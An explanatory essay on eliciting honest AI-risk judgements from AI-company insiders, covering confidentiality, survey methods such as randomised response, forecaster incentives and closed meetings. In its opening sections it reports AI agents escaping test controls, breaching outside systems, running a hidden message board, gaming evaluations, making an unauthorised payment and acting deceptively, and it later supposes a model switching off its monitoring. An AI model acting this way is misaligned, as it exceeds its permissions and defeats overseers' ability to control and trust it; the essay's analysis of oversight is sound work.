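# Eliciting Honest Industry Judgement About AI Risks Under Confidentiality

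## What do AI companies know about risk that outsiders do not, and why might their staff hold it back?

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining estimates, and the reasons for them, from people who know a subject well. Engineers and regulators use it for events that are too rare for them to calculate a rate from past cases. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate from, so any estimate of the chance of one has to rest on judgement. Some of the people best placed to judge work for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. An insider is anyone who works, or used to work, at one of these companies.

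An insider's estimate may lack candour, because the insider doesn't report what they believe, or accuracy, because what they believe is wrong. Anonymity and private meetings address the lack of candour, but may or may not make the estimate more accurate. People easily confuse the two problems because a frank answer tends to sound informed.

### What the companies know

Companies work with their models before anyone else sees them. A July 2025 expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that companies often use new models to speed up their own research before releasing them to the public. Outside evidence about that work depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies also build some models that they never release. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke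 into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, so an outsider estimating the risk from OpenAI's models that June would have left that model out.

Companies also choose which test results to publish. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked without checking back. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal broke the story earlier that day.

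Companies can keep security incidents private for longer. From May 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) took over a little-used German wiki for programmers and traded tips there on cheating in the company's evaluations. Outside researchers discovered the agents' more than 15,000 edits in late August. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) cited two people who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

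A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but happened not to. Outsiders have almost no way to find out about them, since nobody outside the company got hurt. OpenAI later acknowledged a near miss in late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, when an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules.

Staff also know about company plans that outsiders don't. Internal documents that NPR obtained for *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) showed that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, which human reviewers had until then done almost entirely. Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety. These plans matter to anyone forecasting how carefully Meta will check its products in two years, but without a leak only Meta's staff would have known about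 them.

No single employee knows all of this. The people who led OpenAI's response to a security incident in early July did not know about the message board that their colleagues had seen in May. After the Hugging Face breach, the company set up a public page of such cases, which listed 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest were all from June, but OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model had made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that it had no permission to use. An assessor who recruits a few insiders will therefore get only partial views. Some of the most useful evidence may be in logs that nobody at the company has read yet, and respondents can't report what they don't know, even under confidentiality.

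### What pulls reports away from beliefs

The most obvious pressure on staff to stay quiet is contractual. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, repeats a claim from a post on the forum LessWrong that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which AIWI says put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce them.

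A non-disparagement clause penalises criticism but not praise, so it biases the public record of former employees' views in the company's favour. It also makes it harder to learn from former employees who have no complaints, because readers cannot tell them from those the clause has silenced.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names, The Hill reported. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and that the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to block criticism about risk, and to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

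Owning shares gives employees a financial reason to hold back concerns even when no contract clause restricts what they say, because they gain when the market thinks well of the company. The sums have become very large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that could approach $2 trillion for Anthropic and could exceed $1 trillion for OpenAI.

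Companies usually have a legal reason to stay silent about risks, because a written warning can later be used as evidence in court. Four people told Reuters that efforts to widen OpenAI's investigation of its agents had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees also said executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki. Nolan adds that no US law required the company to disclose such an incident. In a share offering, however, the prospectus must set out risks to investors, so a company is in legal danger if it omits one.

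Employees also worry about their careers. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed. Others came out better. Of the six named whistleblowers whose stories AIWI has published, three founded organisations and one still works for the company he criticised. Six well-known cases are weak evidence of the typical outcome, but a bad enough worst case can deter an employee from speaking even if the typical outcome isn't bad.

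Loyalty is harder to spot because it can look like principle. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described colleagues who understand the dangers well but keep competing because they think no rival would act as responsibly. Someone who believes that has a moral reason, besides any financial one, to avoid giving competitors an advantage. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, similarly said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

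Insiders may also have a reason to overstate the risk, because calling a model dangerous implies that it is powerful, and investors pay for power. OpenAI described the Hugging Face breach as a "warning shot" and said its models were now "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit weaknesses across many computer systems. OpenAI was admitting a failure, but it was also describing a formidable product. Coxon evidently expected people to be suspicious of such warnings, because he insisted in his resignation post that AI developers' fears were "not a marketing stunt".

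AIWI's collection of anonymous disclosures contains examples of both tendencies. Meta allegedly submitted a specially optimised version of a model to benchmark tests, which would overstate what its public model could do. According to another disclosure, OpenAI suppressed internal research on the economic harm AI might cause. AIWI drew these examples from published reporting and did not ask the companies for comment. Still, they suggest that whether employees have reason to overstate or understate depends on the question, so the same person may exaggerate what next year's model will do and play down what last month's model did.

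### Speaking openly since 2024

Some insiders now say alarming things under their own names, most visibly when they resign. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. Two former colleagues then publicly backed parts of his account while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what their developers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Marks, who stressed that he was writing in a personal capacity, said that concern increases with seniority among employees. More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had already signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

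A statement that costs the speaker money is good evidence of candour. Coxon's case is strong by that standard, though slightly weakened by the equity he still holds in OpenAI, his previous employer. It is much weaker evidence that he is right. People who resign in protest are also a selected group, and on average they will be gloomier than the colleagues who stay. Coxon himself said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors; he worried about what racing would lead to. Anthropic also has a reputation as the more cautious company, so giving a public estimate of 10% may harm an employee less there than it would elsewhere.

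California has passed the first US state law with protections for AI whistleblowers. In September 2026 OpenAI published six incidents, the first batch under its new voluntary disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that a wiki full of agents does not fit neatly into either category.

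Anonymous disclosure has grown. AIWI identified sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI companies went to journalists anonymously. In one case, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories with internal records and work out which employees had seen the leaked information.

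### Anonymity, confidentiality and secrecy

A promise of anonymity means little unless it specifies who won't learn the participants' names. Four audiences matter for an expert panel, and hiding a name from one of them doesn't reduce the pressure from another.

| Who cannot trace the statement | Pressure this can ease | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow panellists | Deference to senior colleagues, fear of looking foolish | The organisers usually know who said what |
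| Organisers | The wish to please whoever runs or funds the study | Nobody can check the respondent's credentials or ask a follow-up question |
| Employer | Dismissal, lawsuits, loss of equity | Organisers or journalists may know the name |
| Public | Hostile attention, damage to reputation | The employer may know perfectly well who spoke |

Confidentiality differs from anonymity in that someone knows who said what, or holds the information, and has a duty not to pass it on. The people who talked to Reuters about the German wiki were anonymous to the public and presumably hoped to be anonymous to OpenAI, but they relied on confidentiality with the reporters who knew their names. Confidentiality protects a source only if the person who promised it keeps their word, but it allows that person to check that the source works where they say they do.

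Secrecy of content means restricting who can see the information, regardless of who supplied it. For example, a board may receive a test report that names its author, while the public sees neither the name nor the result. In an anonymous leak, the public can read the document but doesn't know who supplied it.

The more specific an insider's evidence, the fewer people could have supplied it, so the details that make a risk estimate useful often reveal its source. A probability alone is fairly safe to share, but adding the unpublished test that prompted it may narrow the possible sources to a team of five. According to AIWI, OpenAI's tool for finding leakers started from the published content and looked for people who had had access to it, so it didn't depend on the source confessing or being named.

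### Truth, error and shift

A simple model helps to keep candour and accuracy apart:

**report = truth + honest error + strategic shift**

Truth here means the probability that a fully informed assessor would give. Honest error is the gap between that probability and the one the expert believes. Strategic shift is the gap between the probability the expert believes and the one the expert states, and it can be positive or negative.

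In a hypothetical case, the true risk of some accident is 5%, but an expert at an AI company believes it is 8% and says 2% in public. The expert's honest error is +3 percentage points and the strategic shift is −6. If a perfectly designed confidential interview removed the shift, the expert would say 8%, which is what they believe but is still 3 points too high.

The candid answer of 8% and the evasive answer of 2% are both three percentage points from the true risk of 5%. The candid answer is closer as a ratio, since it overstates the risk by a factor of 1.6, while the evasive one understates it by a factor of 2.5. But if the expert had lowered the public figure only to 5%, the shift would have cancelled the expert's error, and the candid answer would have been less accurate than the public one. That would be luck, but it shows that more candid answers are not always more accurate.

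The line between error and shift is not always clear. Having most of their savings in company shares may lead an employee to sincerely believe that the risk is low. In the model, this counts as honest error, and anonymity cannot remove it because the employee is already saying what they believe.

Asking more people does not correct a shift that all respondents share. Averaging removes mistakes that point in different directions, since one respondent's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. But if each member of a panel has the same −6 shift, the average shift is −6, whether the panel has ten members or a thousand.

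Suppose that all respondents share the +3 error and the −6 shift, and that their individual answers scatter around the resulting 2% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The standard error of the average is 2 divided by the square root of the number of respondents. With 25 people, it is 0.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 1.2% to 2.8%. With 400 people, it is 0.1 points, and the interval is about 1.8% to 2.2%. Neither interval contains the true 5%, though the larger survey appears more precise.

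Insiders are likely to shift their answers in the same direction, since colleagues sign similar contracts, own the same shares and await the same public offering. Recruiting from several companies helps only to the extent that their incentives differ, and even then opposite shifts cancel only if they are the same size. Averaging does not remove shared errors either. If the whole panel in the example became perfectly candid, its average would settle ever more firmly on 8%.

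## Does anonymity make people more truthful?

Anonymity can reduce the strategic shift in people's answers, but nobody can observe that shift directly on a question like the chance of an AI catastrophe. Survey researchers have measured it on subjects such as drug use, university grades, cheating and votes, where a laboratory test or an official record shows who is lying, or at least how many people are. These subjects are very different from AI, but respondents have much the same worry as an industry insider about what someone will think of them, or do to them, if they tell the truth.

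### Answering without an interviewer

Tourangeau and Yan (2007), in *Sensitive questions in surveys*, reviewed research on surveys about topics such as illicit drugs, abortion and sex. They concluded that misreporting is quite common and largely situational, depending on whether respondents have anything embarrassing to report and on how researchers design the survey. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) cite the review's figure that 30–70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their use.

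The simplest way to get more truthful answers is to let people fill in the form themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Tourangeau and Yan compared the two approaches across seven experiments on illicit drug use. According to Qualtrics' *How to Ask Sensitive Survey Questions* (2018), reported use was a median of 30% higher, in relative terms, when people filled in the form themselves. If 20% of a population used drugs and half of them denied it to an interviewer, that increase would raise reported use from 10% to 13%, still 7 percentage points below the true rate.

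Studies like these usually assume that more confessions mean more honesty. Tourangeau and Smith were able to check this in an experiment they reported in 1996, with more than 300 adults in Cook County, Illinois. Some answered an interviewer's questions about sex, while others entered their answers into a computer themselves. Men tend to report many more opposite-sex partners than women do, which can't be right for a whole population, because each new couple adds one partner to both the men's total and the women's. The gap tended to narrow when people entered their own answers, so privacy seems to have made the answers more accurate as well as more revealing.

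Privacy reduces lying but doesn't eliminate it. In a study described by Höglinger and Jann (2018) in *More is not always better*, Kreuter and colleagues asked university alumni about poor academic performance and checked the answers against the university's records. Alumni lied most to a human interviewer on the telephone, but many also lied to an automated phone system and on a web form. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, in *Size of LGBT Population and Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment*, found substantial underreporting of both LGBT identity and anti-gay views even under anonymous and very private conditions. Some people evidently don't want to admit certain things even when nobody can trace the admission to them.

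One careful trial found no clear benefit from extra privacy at all. Murdoch, Simon and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate*, posted a questionnaire about sexual abuse, combat and mental health to 324 male veterans who had applied for disability benefits. They randomly assigned each man to one of three levels of privacy:

- a visible identification code on the questionnaire itself;
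- a code on the return envelope only, which staff separated from the questionnaire as soon as it arrived;
- no code on either, with a separate postcard to show that the man had replied.

Murdoch and colleagues expected disclosure to rise with each step up in privacy. The share of respondents reporting sexual abuse ranged from 13.6% to 33.3%, but the highest figure came from the men with coded envelopes. Each group returned fewer than 70 questionnaires, so chance could account for part of the spread. The researchers also suggest that privacy conditions may affect who replies more than how honestly they reply.

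If a confidential survey of AI company staff produces gloomier estimates than a named one, the promise of confidentiality may have freed respondents to say what they believe. It may also have attracted the employees with the most to complain about, which would change the average without making anyone more candid. An organiser can tell these explanations apart only by inviting everyone before randomly assigning the privacy conditions, and by knowing something about the people who decline. Murdoch and colleagues learned about non-respondents by hiding a coarse administrative code in the return address printed on each questionnaire, which let them compare the two groups without learning who had written what.

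Anonymity may also make people careless. *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012) describes three studies with college students. Complete anonymity sometimes led students to report more undesirable things about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. Anonymous students were also more prone to giving an acceptable answer instead of working out the right one, which survey researchers call satisficing. This is probably because nobody could hold them accountable for their answers.

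That finding matters more for risk estimates than for questions about drug use, because people can easily remember taking drugs, while estimating a probability well takes an hour or more of thought. If an employee believes the risk is 8% but would have arrived at 5% after working through it properly, anonymity could remove any strategic misreporting but increase the honest error. Students differ from a paid expert panel, but their results suggest hiding names from the employer and the public while letting the organisers keep them, so that someone can ask respondents how they got their numbers.

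### Whether people believe the promise

A promise of confidentiality works only if respondents notice it and trust it. *Confidentiality assurances and response* (Singer, Von Thurn and Miller, 1995) pooled the experiments on such promises and found no general effect of stronger assurances on survey response. Assurances helped slightly when the questions were sensitive.

Assurances of confidentiality can backfire. In experiments that Singer, Hippler and Schwarz published in 1992, more elaborate assurances made people less willing to take part in a survey. Long explanations of legal protection before a harmless questionnaire may reasonably make people worry about what they will be asked. *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation* found that telling people how likely a leak was made no difference to whether they took part, but describing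 the harm a leak could do them had a significant effect.

An honest organiser of an insider panel has to tell employees that they could lose their jobs or shares if their names got out, which may alarm them. Most AI company staff already know this, however, so an elaborate promise of confidentiality is less likely to alarm them than to alarm someone answering questions about household spending.

Staff may also ask whether the promise would survive a subpoena. *Privacy and Confidentiality Research and the U.S. Census Bureau* (Mayer, 2002) reviews decades of interviews and focus groups in which people doubted that the bureau kept their answers confidential, although the law required it to. In a study in Camden, New Jersey, about three-fifths of respondents recalled hearing about the legal protection, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to cooperate. The researchers thought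 they should perhaps have asked whether people believed the protection existed, rather than whether they had heard of it.

Businesses once had good reason to doubt that their census answers would stay confidential. The Census Bureau used to give companies a spare copy of each economic census form for their records. In December 1961 the US Supreme Court ruled that the St. Regis Paper Company had to hand its copies to the Federal Trade Commission. The bureau had kept its promise of confidentiality, but that promise had never covered the copies companies kept. The ruling lowered businesses' confidence in the system, and Congress extended the protection to the companies' copies in October 1962. An AI company employee who drafts answers on a work laptop leaves a similar copy, which the employer can read without a subpoena.

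### Hiding the answer instead of the name

Some survey methods don't depend on trust, because even the organisers can't learn any one person's true answer. In 1965 Warner proposed randomised response, in which chance determines whether a respondent tells the truth.

Suppose an organiser wants to know how many of 60 AI company employees privately put the chance of some catastrophe above 10%. Each employee rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls a 1 must answer "yes", and anyone who rolls a 6 must answer "no". Everyone else answers truthfully. The organiser sees only the answers, so a "yes" may come from an employee's real belief or from a roll of 1.

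One-sixth of the group should say "yes" because of the die, and two-thirds should answer truthfully. Therefore:

**observed share of yes = 1/6 + (2/3 × true share of yes)**

If 40% of the employees say "yes", the organiser subtracts one-sixth, which leaves 23.3%, and divides by two-thirds. The estimated true share is 35%.

The protection is only partial. A worried employee says "yes" five times out of six, and an unworried one says it once in six. If 35% of the group are worried, a manager who somehow saw a particular employee's "yes" could raise their estimate of the chance that the employee is worried from 35% to about 73%. The employee could still plausibly deny being worried, but would not be in a very comfortable position.

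The die also adds noise. With 60 respondents, the standard error of the observed 40% is 6.3 percentage points. Dividing by two-thirds raises it to 9.5, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 16% to 54%. If the same 60 people had answered a direct question truthfully, the standard error would have been about 6 points. The organiser would need about 142 people to get that precision with the die.

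The die is worth using only if enough people would lie when asked directly. In this example, it gives a smaller typical error only if direct questioning would understate the 35% by more than about 7.5 points, meaning that more than one in five worried employees would hide their view. Even that assumes everybody follows the die's instructions.

List experiments hide each person's answer to a sensitive question in a total. The organiser randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group gets a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other gets the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements are true of them. If the average is 1.5 for the short list and 1.8 for the long list, the extra 0.3 must come from the sensitive statement, so that statement is true of about 30% of people.

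A list experiment does not protect respondents whose count is extreme. Someone who receives the five-item list with the sensitive statement and answers "five" has admitted to every item, so the organiser needs harmless statements that rarely all apply to the same person.

The crosswise model combines the two ideas. Respondents get a sensitive question together with an unrelated one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and say only whether their two answers are the same or different. The organiser knows roughly how many birthdays fall in those months, and can use the share of "same" answers to estimate how many people would say "yes" to the sensitive question. Nobody is told to lie, and neither "same" nor "different" looks like the safer answer.

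### Tests against known answers

The best evidence for randomised response comes from a 2011 Mississippi vote on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. Voting "no" was awkward to admit in a conservative state. A poll the day before found 44% of likely voters planning to oppose the amendment, but 57.6% of voters rejected it. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, later telephoned 2,655 people whom public records listed as having voted, in 19 counties where the official "no" vote was 65.3%. They used several survey methods to ask how people had voted on the amendment.

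| Method | Estimated "no" vote, among those who answered | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% | 19% |
| List experiment | 44% | About 2% |
| Randomised response | 63% | 13% |
| Official count | 65.3% | |

For the randomised response, people tossed a coin and answered "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes". Heads should account for 50 percentage points of that. The other 18.5 points come from the half of the sample who tossed tails, so about 37% had voted "yes" and 63% "no".

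In the list experiment, participants whose list included the extra item counted 2.11 items on average, against 1.54 in the other group. That implies a "yes" vote of 56% and a "no" vote of 44%, but the 95% confidence interval for the "no" vote ran from 31% to 57%, even with 1,352 participants. If the standard error scaled with the inverse square root of the sample size, it would be around 32 points for 60 insiders, too large for a list experiment to be useful with a small panel.

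Some respondents apparently didn't follow the coin instructions. Everyone in the sample had voted, so everyone should have answered "yes" to a practice question about turnout, but about 8% said "no". When the interviewers asked how the practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads. Rosenfeld and colleagues recalculated the result assuming that some people had never tossed a coin, and the estimated "no" vote fell to about 55%. That would still be more accurate than the estimate from the direct question, but the near-perfect 63% may be partly due to luck.

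Höglinger and Jann ran a stricter test, because they could compare what people admitted with what they had done. They recruited 6,505 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and had each play a dice game for a $2 bonus. Half the players predicted a roll in private and then reported whether they had been right. Honest players should win one time in six, so the surplus of winners showed that about 25% of players had cheated. The other players won by rolling a six on a digital die, and only about 5% of them cheated, with the computer recording the roll.

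The researchers then asked everyone whether they had reported honestly. In the private game, only 10% of the cheats admitted it when asked directly. A version of randomised response with forced answers did no better. With the crosswise model, almost 30% of cheats admitted it, and the estimated cheating rate rose to a little over 15%, the closest any method came to the true rate.

But the crosswise model also produced false confessions from 10.7% of honest players in the private game and 11.9% in the recorded one. These distort the estimate most when cheating is rare. Among 1,000 players of the recorded game, about 50 would have cheated and 950 would have been honest. About 113 of the honest players would have falsely confessed, more than twice the number who cheated. Asking players directly gave a roughly accurate cheating rate for that game, probably because they could guess that the computer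 had a record.

People can make false confessions without lying, by misunderstanding the instructions and answering at random. They will say "same" half the time, and the crosswise formula then treats them as having a 50% chance of being guilty. If a fifth of honest respondents answered like this, the method would report 10% of all honest respondents as cheats. *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) tests this explanation and defends the method, arguing that random answers don't fully explain its higher estimates. That may be right, but the dice games still show that a higher estimate can contain plenty of error.

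An insider survey could easily make this mistake. If 3% of staff had seen a manager hide a worrying test result, a method with a 10% false positive rate would report about 13%, and confidentiality would seem to have helped staff speak despite corporate pressure.

Practice may partly explain why randomised response did so well in Mississippi and so badly online. Holbrook and Krosnick (2010) found respondents unable or unwilling to use the method properly in one telephone survey and eight internet surveys. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the telephone survey had no practice round and made people keep two questions in mind at once, whereas their own interviewers took respondents through a trial question first. AI researchers would presumably cope with the arithmetic, but they might still refuse to say "yes" to an alarming statement when the die roll required it, particularly if they thought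 someone would later quote the raw percentage.

Direct questions may also bias answers less than people expect. Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias on sensitive subjects was typically below 10 percentage points. When the bias is that small, a noisier method often gives a less accurate estimate, especially in a small sample. The Mississippi vote was an exception, which researchers had chosen to study because they expected people to lie about it. Nobody knows whether asking insiders directly about AI risk would produce a bias as large as Mississippi's or closer to the typical one, and it probably varies by company.

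Another drawback of all these methods for risk assessment is that they produce one percentage for the whole group, so the organiser can't ask a respondent for reasons, check one person's past forecasts or give more weight to those who have been right before. They are better suited to narrow questions, such as how many staff have seen a safety concern go unreported, than to estimating the risk itself.

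### Economic forecasters with and without names

Professional forecasters resemble a risk panel more than voters or dice players do. Like AI insiders, they estimate an uncertain future, and their careers depend partly on how their estimates look. Economists have studied whether forecasters publish forecasts that differ from what they believe, and in which direction.

In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen developed two models that predict opposite distortions. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%. One forecaster has private evidence pointing to 4%, gives it the same weight as the common view, and so honestly expects 3%. If clients take forecasts at face value and judge talent by how close each one comes, this forecaster has a reason to publish something like 2.5%. Economists call this shift toward the common view herding. Forecasters with poor information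 tend to end up far from the truth, and staying near the common view is fairly safe.

In a contest where only the best forecast wins, the same person may publish 3.7%. A forecast of 2.5% would compete with many similar ones. A forecast of 3.7% is less likely to be close, but it would win alone if growth turned out high.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) found signs of the second pattern in 20 years of growth forecasts from the Blue Chip survey, which publishes forecasters' names. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed far from it. The size of these departures varied by industry, in a pattern consistent with the firms that gain most from publicity encouraging the boldest forecasts.

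Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic forecasts and microeconomic forecasters*, used named forecasts from Business Week to study how the same pressures change over a career. As forecasters grew older and better established, their predictions became more radical and less accurate. A junior forecaster without an established reputation has more reason to stay close to the consensus.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia knows who responds to its Survey of Professional Forecasters but publishes each forecast under a code number. In 1997 Tom Stark, an economist at the bank, worked from an earlier version of Lamont's paper to repeat its test on this survey, and got contradictory results. One would expect this if publishing names caused the distortion, since forecasters can't build a reputation on numbers that readers can't attribute to them. But the two surveys differ in other ways, and nobody assigned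 forecasters to them at random.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also doubted that anonymity changes much in practice. Forecasters often seem to give an anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication. This saves work, and the survey's editor, who knows their names, would notice any difference. AI insiders who have stated a probability in public may well repeat it in a confidential survey for similar reasons. People who have never published a number probably have the most to add.

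The theory also suggests that candour won't always raise estimates of AI risk. A named employee who privately believes the risk is 2% may give a higher number if most colleagues say 10%, and someone with a following for dire warnings may exaggerate a private estimate of 20%. Both would give a lower number in confidence. Publishing a committee's transcripts puts the same reputational pressures on its members. Anonymity also removes the professional reward for being right, so an organiser may want to replace it with another incentive, such as later scoring or the Bayesian truth serum, a payment rule meant to reward honest answers.

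### Picking out one person in a team of 50

Large surveys protect people's anonymity partly through their size. The hidden codes in Murdoch and colleagues' questionnaires recorded age band, branch of service and whether the veteran received benefits, but each combination could fit hundreds of thousands of veterans. In a small organisation, a few facts like these can identify one person. Qualtrics gives the example of a company with only one Hispanic woman over 50. A survey that asks about ethnicity, sex and age would not be anonymous for her.

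Frontier AI companies employ thousands of people, but the people who know about a particular danger may all belong to a team of 50. A survey of that team might ask for sex, one of three bands for length of service, one of four job types and one of two offices, which makes 48 possible combinations of answers. If people were spread evenly and at random across the combinations, each would have about a 36% chance of being the only person with theirs, so about 18 of the 50 would have a unique combination. Asking whether the respondent has a doctorate would raise that number to about 30.

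Real teams are less evenly distributed than that, which makes people in common jobs harder to identify and everyone else easier. For example, the only woman among the long-serving security engineers would be easy for her manager to identify. If she realises this while filling in the form, she may answer less candidly, even if the cover letter promises anonymity.

Removing the background questions from the published results doesn't always protect respondents, because averages can also reveal individual answers. Suppose a team of 12 reports an average risk estimate of 10%. One member leaves, the other 11 repeat their answers, and the new average is 8%. The answers added up to 120 before and 88 after, so the person who left must have said 32%. A unanimous result can expose a whole group. If a report states that all four interpretability researchers at one company put the risk above 10%, their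 manager knows that each of them did, without having to identify anyone's form.

Written reasons are harder still to protect, because a colleague may recognise a respondent from a favourite phrase.

Organisers can ask fewer background questions, offer wide bands as answers, and withhold results for groups below a minimum size. They can also merge companies, so that a reader sees "safety staff at three developers" instead of one named team. But the merged figure doesn't show whether one company's staff are much more worried than another's, which may be what a regulator most wants to know.

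## Do closed meetings produce franker and better judgement?

Anonymous surveys usually stop participants from questioning one another's reasons. In a closed meeting, experts can argue face to face while outsiders learn only part of what happened. Organisers hope this confidentiality makes people franker. It might also make the group's conclusion more accurate, if members share evidence they would otherwise withhold, or less accurate, if they prepare less carefully when outsiders aren't watching.

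### What a meeting can close

An organiser can decide separately whether outsiders learn who attended, who said what, and what the group discussed. The organiser can also decide whether to keep a record and when to release it. Before 1993, for example, the committee that sets US interest rates published its members' votes and a short summary without names. It now also publishes near-verbatim transcripts after five years.

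The best-known arrangement is the Chatham House Rule, which dates from 1927, according to RFF's *Chatham House Rule*. Under the rule, written by the London think tank Chatham House, participants may use whatever they hear but may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for or who else was there. When that isn't strict enough, Chatham House can hold an event off the record instead.

The Chatham House Rule protects a speaker's name but not the information they share. Suppose an engineer at an AI company tells a meeting held under the Rule that an unreleased model switched off its own monitoring during a test. A competitor in the room is free to use that information. The engineer's employer may hear the story and work out who knew about the test, and the Rule does not release the engineer from a confidentiality agreement. Political Dictionary's *Chatham House Rule* notes that the Rule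 relies on trust, sometimes backed by excluding offenders from future meetings. Exclusion is a mild penalty, given that the engineer could lose a job because of the breach.

### Pressure inside the room

Members of a closed meeting can still see one another, so a junior expert may hesitate to contradict a senior one. The Delphi method is meant to avoid this by keeping panellists anonymous to each other. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, consists of seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of twelve regional banks. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis bank, said that a young, career-minded president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more moderately. His remark appeared in a book in 1987, when members still believed their discussions were private.

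Members also say things in the room that they won't put on the public record. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compared what members said in discussion with how they voted. They disagreed about short-term interest rates around 30% of the time in discussion, but the official dissent rate was 7.5%. With 12 voters, that is roughly three or four members disagreeing in discussion at each meeting and one dissenting in the vote. Some members may have changed their minds during the discussion, but the committee nearly always passed then-chair Alan Greenspan's proposals unmodified.

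Meade cites a study that found a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where dissent was 40% in the justices' internal votes and 9% in their official decisions. Rates of official dissent vary between committees, and the Bank of England's averaged 17% in the years after mid-1998. A unanimous report from a closed panel on AI risk could therefore hide a lot of disagreement, unless the panel also published the range of its members' private estimates.

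### Saying what an able person would say

Economists use the term "career concerns" for people's wish to look competent to future employers, voters or colleagues. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) shows how this wish can make an adviser less useful when people can see the advice. Observers don't know how able the adviser is, so they judge from the advice and what happens afterwards. If able advisers are more likely to reach a particular conclusion, anyone who announces that conclusion looks more able. An adviser with evidence against that conclusion then has a reason to ignore the evidence.

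Prat's numerical example can be retold with an adviser who may warn that a product is dangerous. There is a 50% chance that the product is dangerous and a 50% chance that the adviser is able, though the adviser doesn't know their own ability. If the product is dangerous, an able adviser's evidence always points to danger. In all other cases, the evidence is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose that everyone can see the advice and expects it to be honest:

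- If the danger is real and the adviser said "safe", observers know that the adviser isn't able.
- If the danger is real and the adviser said "dangerous", observers put the chance that the adviser is able at two-thirds.
- If there is no danger, either answer leaves that chance at one-half.

An adviser never looks worse for saying "dangerous" than for saying "safe", and sometimes looks better, so every adviser has a reason to say "dangerous" whatever the evidence. The advice becomes useless and is right only half the time.

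Now suppose observers learn whether the advice was right, but not what it was. They put the chance that the adviser is able at 60% if the advice was right and 40% if it was wrong. The adviser now does best by following the evidence, and is right 62.5% of the time. This example produces false alarms, but it would produce false reassurance if able advisers could instead always recognise a safe product.

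But if able advisers in the same example also recognised safe products at least 75% of the time, they could give honest advice in public without harming their reputations. Publishing the advice would then be better because observers could learn more about which advisers were good at the job.

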